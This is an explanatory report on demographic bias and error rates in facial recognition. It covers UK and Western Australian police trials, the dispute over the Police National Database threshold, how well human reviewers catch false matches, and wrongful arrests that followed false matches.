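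False matches were rare in Chelmsford. The system misidentified six people, four of them Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If each of the six had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more would be Black about 4% of the time. The chance of three or more is 17%, so the finding depends on one person. It is weak evidence of a gap, but it agrees with the laboratory's results at lower thresholds. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's public account of the two studies, nevertheless states that neither found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

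Essex says it also paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge report, while it waited for the laboratory's results. It asked the supplier to improve the software, and the supplier reported that it had reduced the disparity. The force also consulted the local data ethics committee and Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. The committee advised it not to favour either study. Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without exceptional need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would increase the share of sought people found by 1.7 percentage points, but he doubted this was worth the extra false alarms. Essex decided to resume deployments at 55.

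Essex's decision relies on the supplier's claim that the update reduced the disparity, and neither study compared the software before and after the update. Replaying the laboratory's video and repeating the Chelmsford walks with the new version would have tested the claim.

Operational records cannot show how accurate the software is for each group. By February 2026, Essex had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, with 350 correct alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests. With watchlists averaging 2,000 faces, the laboratory's estimate would give about 50 false alerts. That estimate is based on three people, and none of the White volunteers had a false alert at that threshold, so a mostly White crowd should produce fewer. Essex may also count only false alerts that led officers to approach someone. The force found no disparity in what happened after an alert, but it does not routinely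 record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so it cannot tell what share of each group the software recognised.

### Why unequal recognition matters

Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people wanted for similar offences walk past a camera, and the software recognises 55 of the Black people and 45 of the White people. Officers could then arrest ten more Black people than White people, even though the two groups behaved identically and the software misidentified nobody. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that this difference in an offender's chance of being caught warranted further investigation.

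Missed identifications also harm people, and that harm falls unequally when the software recognises some groups less often than others. If it recognises women less often than men, as it did in Chelmsford, a missing woman on the watchlist is less likely to be found than a missing man. The National Physical Laboratory treats a false alert as generally worse for the person affected than a missed identification. A police force could also argue that everyone recognised was rightly on the list, and that the remedy for unequal recognition is to catch more White offenders rather than fewer Black ones.

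### The Western Australia trial

Police in Western Australia ran a live trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts (nine of them incorrect) and 122 arrests. The watchlist held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

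The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing the same nine by the total number of alerts gives 3.1%, or about one alert in 32. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the risk to a passer-by, while the second shows an officer how often an alert is wrong. Neither counts the wanted people the system missed, and the published results do not include that number or a breakdown of errors by demographic group.

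The force cites testing by NIST and the National Physical Laboratory on accuracy across groups, which it says showed "minimal demographic variation in controlled environments". The laboratory's main categories are Asian, Black and White, as British police record them, so its results do not show how accurate the system is for Aboriginal Australians specifically. The state's privacy regulator, OIC WA (2026), had no input into the trial's design. It warned in July that false matches were a known risk in variable conditions and for populations with higher error rates.

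CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a seller's blog, cites a Yahoo News Australia report that police had linked the first eight incorrect alerts to darker skin, poor lighting and low-quality reference photographs. The force's summary does not mention this. An internal evaluation is to follow, and it would be most useful if it broke down the nine errors and included a staged test to measure misses.

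### A minimum test plan

1. Before testing, write down the exact software version, cameras, settings, threshold and source of reference photographs, and the results that would stop the deployment. A deployer that sets its limits afterwards will be tempted to fit them to the results.

2. Run the software on stored images that are as poor as the real ones, including thumbnails and side-on pictures if the watchlist will contain them. The detective unit can use probe images from old cases in which other evidence established who the person was. It should leave out cases solved by facial recognition, since those contain only its successes.

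3. Search against a much larger database than the real one to bring out false matches. The shop with 300 people on its watchlist could ask a laboratory to test against 30,000 faces and divide the resulting rate by 100, after checking at several sizes that the rate rises in proportion.

4. Walk volunteers past the deployer's own cameras, at the times of day and year when it will use them. With 100 people in each of two groups, and about half of them recognised, the measured gap is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. With 400 in each, the uncertainty falls to about seven. A smaller test cannot show that the software treats groups equally.

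5. Report the number of people, searches, errors and rejected images for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and for each age group, with the range within which the true rate probably lies. Where a group has too few people for a useful answer, the report should call the result unknown.

6. Start with a limited live period. Log every alert, including those that staff dismiss at once, and keep sending volunteers through so that misses remain visible. A police force should also record the make-up of its watchlist.

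7. Keep the test footage, and run it again whenever the supplier changes the software or the deployer changes the threshold. New cameras, or a new source of watchlist photographs, call for new walks.

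## Setting the threshold and counting the people wrongly flagged

A deployer with test results at several thresholds still has to choose one. The best-documented example comes from the UK's Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory published error rates at five thresholds for the database's software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. By then, police chiefs had raised the threshold because of the laboratory's findings and lowered it again a month later.

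### One algorithm at several thresholds

The table shows the National Physical Laboratory's rates as errors per 1,000 searches of about 180,000 images. Here a miss means the software did not return the right person among its top two matches. At a threshold of 0.90, no group had any false positives.

| Person in the probe image | Misses at 0.90 | Misses at 0.85 | Misses at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.70 |
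|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 31 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 480 |
| Asian men | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 53 | 386 |
| Black women | 99 | 20 | 6 | 12 | 99 | 716 |
| Black men | 170 | 47 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 268 |
| White women | 79 | 32 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 149 |
| White men | 95 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Everyone | 81 | 26 | 10 | 2 | 27 | 326 |

Accuracy differs between the groups at every one of these settings. At 0.90 the software flags nobody wrongly, but it finds only 83.0% of the Black men who are in the database, against 99.0% of the Asian men. At 0.80 it finds 99.0% of people overall, but 9.9% of searches for Black women who are not in the database return a wrong person, against 0.1% for White women. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.80 was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

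The effect of lowering the threshold depends on whom the police are looking for. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches and the right person is in the database for half of them. On average, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds eight more of the right people and adds 12 or 13 searches that return a wrong person, but this average hides a large difference between groups. If all 1,000 searches are for White men, the force finds nine more people and adds no false positives, whereas if they are all for Black women, it finds seven more and adds over 40 false positives.

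Journalists and campaigners have mostly quoted the ratio between groups. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. That is the ratio at a threshold of 0.80. It falls to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, where false positives are far more common for both groups. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise. The FPIR for all White volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, which is what a single volunteer who happened to resemble someone in the database would produce. The laboratory did find a highly significant difference between White volunteers and the others, so only the size of the gap is in doubt.

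All these figures come from sharp pictures. The testers also marked the eyes by hand on 28 probe images whose first results looked anomalous, a step that a busy operator may skip.

### Who appears among the candidates

Most wrong candidates share the sex and ethnicity of the person in the probe image, so who gets wrongly flagged depends partly on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results for different mixes of probe images, including one with equal numbers from each group and one that matched police arrest figures. The next table converts the laboratory's percentages into the number of wrong people ranked first in 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.70, when the person sought is not in the database.

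| Group | Share of arrests | Wrong people ranked first, equal mix | Wrong people ranked first, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 68 | 5 |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 65 | 35 |
| Black women | 1.0% | 126 | 12 |
| Black men | 8.6% | 41 | 21 |
| White women | 13.3% | 27 | 18 |
| White men | 69.2% | 14 | 38 |

Changing the mix raises White men's share of the wrong candidates from 4% to 29% and lowers Black women's from 37% to 9%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. But the bias remains with the arrest mix, where Black women are the subject of 1% of the searches and make up 9% of the wrong candidates, while White men are the subject of 69% and make up 29%.

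The demographic mix of the people searched also changes the overall FPIR. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 2.7% for the volunteers. Reweighting the group rates to match arrests lowers it to about 0.55%, because most searches are then for White men, who had no false positives at that threshold. Of the five or six false positives in 1,000 such searches, about four would come from the 72 searches for Asian men and one from the ten searches for Black women.

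### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The Home Office puts the Police National Database at about 19 million custody images, 106 times as many as in the laboratory's test. The formula for a database of N faces, FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, gives a way to scale up a measured rate:

FPIR in the large database = 1 − (1 − FPIR in the small one)ᵏ

Here k is how many times larger the second database is than the first. At a threshold of 0.80, the chance that a search of the test database produces no false positives is 0.973. The chance of searching 106 such databases without a false positive is 0.973 to the power of 106, or about 0.06, so the FPIR rises from 2.7% to about 94%. At a threshold of 0.85, it rises from 0.2% to about 19%.

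The perfect result at 0.90 does not guarantee a perfect result on the real database either. Even if the laboratory's 3,914 non-mated searches had all been independent, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.08%, which scales up to about 8% on the real database. The searches came from only 401 people, so the true rate could be higher still.

Real systems can depart from the formula for several reasons:

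- The 94% assumes that every search carries the same risk. Scaling the rates for White, Asian and Black volunteers separately gives about 4%, 99% and nearly 100%. With equal numbers of searches for each, the average is about two-thirds.
- The test database held about 30,000 images from each of six groups, and the real one has a different make-up. If it matched arrests, it would hold about 190,000 images of Black women, only six times as many as the test. If all their false matches came from within their own group, the FPIR for Black women would rise from 9.9% to about 49%.
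- Ten photographs of one person do not give ten independent chances of a false match. Relatives work in the other direction. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those of true matches, and the laboratory left that pair out of its false positive figures.
- Some search software, as NIST cautions, does not compare the probe image with each stored face separately.

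Operational figures are another reason not to take the 94% literally. Before police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024, 56% of searches of the real database returned a possible match, and that figure includes searches for people who were in it. The formula is more useful as a warning that a low FPIR on a small database is no evidence of a low one on a database a hundred times larger.

### Why most live alerts can be wrong

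In live use, almost everyone who passes the camera is not on the watchlist, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. If b is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, then

share of alerts that are right = (b × TPIR) / (b × TPIR + (1 − b) × FPIR)

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, of whom ten are on the watchlist. The system recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It produces nine true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 92% of the alerts are wrong, even though the system misclassified only about 0.1% of the people scanned.

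London's Metropolitan Police did far better than this in 2024–25. POST reports that 2,067 of its 2,077 live alerts were correct, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%, over 300 times lower than in the example. The force also scanned many people on its watchlist. Its figures imply about 3.3 million scanned faces, with one correct alert for every 1,600. If the same system were used where only three in every million passers-by were recognisable watchlist members, half of its alerts would be wrong, so a force cannot promise that the share of correct alerts in one city centre will hold elsewhere.

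The shop with 300 people on its watchlist is more like the invented camera. Suppose it has 10,000 visits a week, two of them by people on the list. An FPIR of 0.1% gives ten false alerts a week and at most two true ones. If Black customers make 2,000 of the visits and have an FPIR of 0.3%, against 0.05% for everyone else, the shop's average FPIR would still be 0.1%, but Black customers would get six of the ten false alerts.

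### How police chiefs raised the threshold and then lowered it

The Home Office added facial searches to the Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded the software in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that the department's own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The department commissioned the laboratory's study in winter 2023. It received the draft findings in March 2024, and they showed a potential bias, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones.

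Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. According to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month. In the documents, the council acknowledges that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but says it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

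Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October. The Home Office published it on 4 December 2025, almost 21 months after receiving the draft findings. For most of that time, the police ran searches at a setting they knew was biased, while the public was unaware of the bias.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing". Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, complained that people in government and policing had known of the failures without telling the communities affected.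 According to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias*, they said the police could not be left to assess their own work.

### The police defence and the critics' reply

The police argue that missed matches matter because a search that returns nobody cannot help identify a violent offender or a dead body. The Home Office adds that a trained operator and an investigating officer both examine every possible match, that results are intelligence, not evidence, and that officers must look for corroboration before they act. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

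Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, replied that the episode raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights."

Misses are harmful, and the laboratory's figures for Black men at 0.90 show that a strict threshold also affects groups unequally. But the forces complained about lost leads, and a lead here is any search that returns a possible match, whether or not the match is the right person. The drop from 56% to 14% therefore does not measure how many correct identifications the police lost.

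The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate. Suppose operational images were as good as the test images and the raised threshold was no higher than 0.90, where the software still finds about 92% of the people in the database. If only 14% of searches at the raised threshold returned anyone, the right person was in the database for at most about 15% of searches. So at the lower threshold, at least 41 of every 56 searches with a result returned only wrong people.

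Operational images are often much worse than that, and a poor image lowers the scores of true matches, so some of the lost leads must have been correct. Scottish figures suggest that many were not. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that about 98% of Police Scotland's searches produced no match, where "match" appears to mean a useful result rather than a list of candidates. If the software returned candidates in about half of those searches, almost all of the candidates led to no useful result.

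Police could have measured the loss by taking cases already solved by other means and counting how many candidates scoring between the two thresholds were correct. Wilding and Boffey describe no such check. Police could also have used the results to judge whether an intermediate setting was worth trying. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes about nine in ten of the false positives for Black women and lowers the share of people found from 99.0% to 97.4%.

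A lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wrote to the Home Secretary about alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, one of them made after the laboratory's report. It asked how the Home Office was keeping count. Human checks can stop a false match from leading to an arrest, but they do not change which faces the software shows the officer.

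### The algorithm and threshold in late 2026

The old algorithm still appears to be in service. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test its replacement, from Idemia, early in 2026. In a written answer on 25 March, Jones said police would test the new service "in the coming months" before any decision to roll it out. The police inspectorate reported in November that the algorithm behind retrospective searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That finding fits Cognitec's software but not the Idemia algorithm as the laboratory tested it.

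Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached 5.9, so the police were arguing over the threshold of software that its developer had already replaced several times. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company as saying its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. NIST's verification tests give this some support. The false match rate for West African women over 65, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 Cognitec algorithm to 0.5% for one from 2024. That is still one in 200, and the tests do not cover the exact algorithm in version 5.9.

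The Home Office and the NPCC both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the threshold in December 2025. Jones told Parliament in March that one chief constable sets it for all forces on the NPCC's behalf and that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, but she did not give the number. A month later she said that independent testing was important because it helped determine the setting for an algorithm. So the Home Office supplies the system and pays for the test, but a chief constable decides how to act on the results.

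Two published figures suggest that police were still using a permissive threshold in early 2026, and there is no published sign of a stricter one since. The Home Office said in December 2025 that at the operational setting the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, it found such people in 97.4% of searches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the operational setting was probably 0.80 or lower. CaraComp, citing the inspectorate, reports that 74% of 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. Under the stricter setting of 2024, only 14% did.

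The Home Office told the public in December 2025 that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". If the threshold was 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in a database of 180,000 images produced a false match. If it was 0.75, more than one in three did.

### Working back from the number of people

A deployer can avoid much of this trouble by first deciding how many people it is willing to flag wrongly, then finding the threshold that keeps to that number. Suppose the shop will accept two false alerts in a week of 10,000 visits. It then needs an FPIR of 0.02%. Because each visitor is compared with a watchlist of 300 people, that requires a false match rate of about one in 1.5 million comparisons, some 45 times stricter than the overall rate at which NIST compares verification algorithms. The shop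 should apply the limit to the group with the highest rate as well as to the average. If the resulting threshold misses most of the people on the watchlist, the software is not good enough for the job, and lowering the threshold would wrongly flag more customers.

The detective unit should run its solved cases at several thresholds and count the correct and incorrect matches returned for each demographic group. It may decide that a murder or a missing child justifies a lower threshold than shoplifting. It can write down that exception in advance, with a limit on the number of candidates and the name of the officer who must approve it.

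Whoever sets the threshold should record its value, the date, the expected errors for each group and the reason for accepting them. Growth in the database is a reason to recalculate those errors. If false positives are rare and rise in proportion to the size of the database, growth from 16.5 million to 19 million images produces about 15% more of them at the same threshold.

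## Relying on people to catch false matches

Even a well-chosen threshold lets some false matches through. Deployers usually answer that a person checks every match, as the Home Office did when it published the error rates of the Police National Database. The protection this gives depends on how often the person notices that two similar faces belong to different people.

### An experiment with 801 reviewers

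Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people catch false matches from four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. They ran the algorithms on good portraits of 2,087 people and collected pairs of strangers whom each algorithm would wrongly match at a lenient, medium or strict threshold. From each of these three levels they took the three highest-scoring pairs, then added three pairs of photos of the same person with fairly low scores, for a total of 12 pairs per algorithm.

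The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each saw the 12 pairs from one algorithm and rated them on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The volunteers had no time limit and were not told what the algorithm had decided. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

| Pairs shown | Algorithm's false match rate (FMR) | Share that reviewers called the same person |
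|---|---|---|
| Strangers, lenient setting | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Strangers, medium setting | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Strangers, strict setting | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |
| True pairs | | 67% |

So untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest false matches. Their failures more than doubled between the lenient and the strict setting, because only strangers who look very alike score above a strict threshold. (The paper's discussion says that detection itself fell by more than half, but on its own results detection fell from 91.5% to 79%.)

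The reviewers also rejected a third of the true pairs. That figure may be too high, since the true pairs were among the less obvious ones and nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have taught reviewers to answer "different". Still, deployers seldom mention this drawback when they promise human review.

How well reviewers caught false matches also depended on the algorithm. At the strict setting, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% of those from the worst, according to the paper's sensitivity figures. Accuracy tables would not have shown buyers this difference, and Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers test how well people catch an algorithm's errors before choosing it.

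These results do not justify a looser threshold. In a million comparisons between strangers, an FMR of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would miss about 88 at the rates in the experiment. An FMR of one in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would miss about two. But a deployer that measures its reviewers on easy pairs cannot assume that they will catch the same share of hard ones.

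Human review also leaves many errors when most alerts are false. The hypothetical camera that scanned 100,000 people produced nine true alerts and about 100 false ones. Reviewers as good as these volunteers would keep six of the true alerts and between eight and 21 of the false ones, so most of the people they sent officers to stop would still be misidentified.

### Why a search of millions finds the hardest lookalikes

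Someone checking a passport at a counter compares a traveller with one photograph. If the traveller is an impostor using a borrowed passport, he may not look much like the photograph. A search of the Police National Database, by contrast, lists the most similar images, according to POST. A stranger at the top of that list is there because, out of millions of people, he looks most like the person in the probe image.

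The formula for false positives in a database of N faces shows how the difficulty grows. The closest stranger has an even chance of scoring above s when

(1 − FMR at s)ᴺ = 1/2

which makes the FMR at s about 0.69/N. The next table applies this to the invented Group A, whose scores average 0.10 for strangers and 0.70 for true pairs.

| Faces in the database | Typical score of the closest stranger | Share of true pairs that score lower |
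|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.38 | 0.4% |
| 180,000 | 0.55 | about 10% |
| 19 million | 0.64 | about 30% |

The closest stranger in the shop's watchlist of 300 looks quite unlike the customer, while the closest stranger in a database of 19 million looks more like the person in the probe image than many people look like their own photographs. Real scores will differ, but any large database will contain close lookalikes.

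Searching 19 million faces also gives reviewers closer lookalikes than Edakoth and colleagues tested. The closest stranger among that many faces is the kind of lookalike who turns up about once in 27 million comparisons, while the rarest in their tests turn up about once in a million. They expect reviewers to do worse on rarer lookalikes and on the poor images that police often have.

An older experiment with real candidate lists supports them. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists that an algorithm had drawn from a large database of passport photographs and asked them to find the matching face, if there was one. Participants made errors in more than half of the trials with adult faces and more than 60% of those with children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. The algorithm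 is long out of date, but a better one would have put even closer lookalikes on the lists.

### Deference, hurry and faces from other groups

The volunteers in the 2026 study never saw the algorithm's answer, but an operator who opens a list of possible matches always does. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of seeing an earlier answer by asking 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces, some of them labelled with a prior decision that the faces did or did not match. The labels moved people's ratings by a full step on the scale. The effect was the same whether the volunteers thought the decision came from a computer or a person, although they trusted people less.

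The labels did not make anyone worse at telling faces apart. They changed how much resemblance people wanted before they said "same". Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(true pairs accepted) − z(false pairs accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means guessing. For the strict pairs in the 2026 experiment it was 1.24. Suppose that seeing the word "match" makes those reviewers half a standard deviation more willing to accept a pair. Their d′ stays at 1.24, but they now accept 83% of true pairs instead of 67%, and 38% of false ones instead of 21%. A supervisor who looked only at how many correct matches the reviewers confirmed would conclude that they had improved.

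*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), a study designed with automated passport gates in mind, found the same weakness. Most of the labels in its three experiments were correct, as they would be with a good system, and accuracy fell on the pairs with wrong labels. This weakens the case for human review, because the reviewer is needed only for those pairs.

*Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) found that people matched faces less accurately under time pressure. A shop guard has to decide on a match within moments, while a detective can usually take an hour. Seeing the customer in person helps less than one might expect. In a 1997 experiment in a British supermarket, cashiers accepted more than half of the credit cards that carried someone else's photograph.

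Most people also find it harder to tell apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 39 papers on memory for faces. People were about 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was from their own group, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was from another group. In later work, British and Egyptian volunteers showed the same effect when they compared photographs side by side, without relying on memory.

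False matches mostly pair people of the same sex and ancestry, and many algorithms produce more of them for Black and Asian faces. A mostly White team of reviewers would therefore get the most false matches from the groups it finds hardest to judge. It is unknown how far the algorithms' and reviewers' weaknesses add up in practice. Edakoth and colleagues recruited 349 Black and 250 White volunteers but report only combined results for the two groups.

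### How wrong matches became arrests

In January 2023 a man in Detroit reported a robbery and carjacking. A detective obtained petrol station video of a woman returning the man's phone and requested a facial recognition search. According to Kashmir Hill's *Eight Months Pregnant and Arrested After False Facial Recognition Match* (2023) in the New York Times, the search returned a 2015 police photograph of Porcha Woodruff. Although a much newer driving licence picture existed, the detective put the 2015 photograph in a line-up of six, and the victim chose Woodruff.

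Police arrested her at home on 16 February and held her for about 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, but nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month. At least two checks had failed before the arrest. The line-up used the old picture, and no one asked whether the suspect could have been in the last weeks of pregnancy.

Christopher Gatlin's case lasted much longer. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025) reports that two men beat a security guard on a railway platform near St Louis in December 2020 and left him with a brain injury. Months later, with no suspect, a detective searched local police photographs using a still from blurred video that showed an attacker in a hood and surgical mask. A rule against searching with such images would have kept facial recognition out of the case.

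The software returned several people, including Gatlin, who had no apparent link to the scene. The victim had said he remembered almost nothing, but the detective showed him a line-up and prompted him until he chose Gatlin. Under local policy, officers should not base any decision on a search result alone, and the victim's identification appeared to meet that requirement. Gatlin spent about 16 months in jail and needed more than two years to clear his name.

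New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public-lewdness incident in Manhattan. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes him as saying that the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. Here too, the software had suggested him and a witness had then picked him from a set of photographs. Comparing his height with the suspect's would have been a better check than the witness's identification.

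In all three cases police treated the line-up as independent confirmation of the software's match, but it was not independent. An officer normally fills a line-up with people who fit a general description, whereas the software's candidate is there because his face is one of the closest to the culprit's among perhaps hundreds of thousands. Even a witness with a perfectly accurate memory might well choose him. The witness would then be making the same mistake as the software for the same reason, so the witness's identification adds very little to the evidence.

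CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has confirmed at least seven misidentifications, six of them involving Black people. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests. Both counts are minimums, since a defendant who never learns that a facial recognition search took place cannot challenge it. The Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

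The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, does not think better checks would make police use of facial recognition acceptable. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that police have repeatedly shown they cannot be trusted with the technology, and that it is too dangerous even if fully accurate. The three arrests support the first claim better than the second, because each depended on a wrong match that an ordinary enquiry could have exposed.

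### Reviews that did not happen

Most experiments assume that someone reviews the match, but New York City's Department of Investigation found in November 2026 that this was often untrue. The police department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, and roughly a third went ahead without a supervisor's review. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) puts the number at 8,700. The police department's policy calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest", but that rule depends on someone checking that officers follow it.

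Investigators also broke policy by searching with publicly available photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects. Georgetown University's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) described an earlier case in which New York detectives thought a suspected beer thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with Harrelson's picture. A reviewer cannot correct such a search, because even a perfect comparison would only establish that the candidate resembles the celebrity.

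The Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations. Counting the missing reviews measures whether the police follow the rule. To find out whether review catches false matches, the police would also need to record how many matches supervisors reject and how many of those rejections are correct.

In December 2025, police chiefs in England and Wales said they were confident that training and established practice protected the public from the bias in the Police National Database's software. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. Its findings, published in November 2026, do not support that confidence. CaraComp reports that in some cases officers "placed excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Forces had also kept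 custody photographs that they should have deleted.

The workload helps to explain the temptation. About three-quarters of retrospective searches returned a possible match, so operators had some 215,000 sets of faces to judge in the year to March 2026, or about 590 a day. The inspectorate had encouraged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update.

The data protection regulator had come to similar conclusions in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the regulator found higher compliance in live use than in retrospective use, and asked for better training, senior oversight and records. Retrospective searches, which use the largest database and produce the closest lookalikes, therefore have the weaker controls.

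This evidence doesn't show how many people the police wrongly questioned or arrested. "In some cases" could mean a handful or several thousand, and incomplete records make the number hard to find out. But police leaders can no longer cite checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer as if both always took place.

### When the person makes the mistake

Shop staff can also introduce errors. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff ordered Warren Rajah out of a Sainsbury's in south London. One of them had looked back and forth between a phone and his face, then nodded to her colleagues. The alert was about someone else. Sainsbury's and Facewatch, which supplies the system, said that the technology had worked and that staff had approached the wrong man.

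Staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long in April 2025 that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. CCTV showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. Facewatch again blamed human error. If Long was wrongly on the watchlist and the system correctly recognised him, a careful comparison of the faces would only have confirmed the match. The shop needed to check the evidence of theft before adding him to the list.

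Suppliers that offer human review as the safeguard against their software's errors should share responsibility for the reviewers' mistakes, even if they are right that the software did not cause these incidents. When a guard wrongly throws out a customer, the whole system has failed, and its error rate should include the guard's mistakes. US regulators took a similar view of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose staff had confronted innocent customers after false alerts.

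### What makes review work better

The best evidence supports using skilled examiners. In the passport experiment, specialists with long training and experience beat both the students and the ordinary officers by 20 percentage points. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They measured accuracy as the chance that a participant rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. The median was 0.93 for forensic examiners, who had up to three months to compare 20 pairs, and 0.68 for students.

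Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) evaluated four courses in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* and found that those lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, while a longer one brought modest gains on some tests. Training alone therefore doesn't show that an operator can compare faces accurately, and a deployer should ask for the operator's score on a test with known answers.

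Good evidence also supports getting a second opinion, provided that the two people judge separately. Phillips and colleagues found that combining ratings examiners had made alone gave more accurate results than using a single examiner's rating. Combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score was more accurate still. That examiner had not seen the algorithm's score beforehand, whereas an officer who opens a ranked list sees the algorithm's ranking before judging the faces.

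Requiring both reviewers to agree on a match screens out more false matches but also rejects more true ones. If two reviewers each accept 21% of false matches and 67% of true ones, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 4% of the false matches but just 45% of the true ones. Reviewers will often make the same mistake on the same pair, however, so the rule will catch fewer false matches than this calculation suggests. The second reviewer should at least not know what the first decided.

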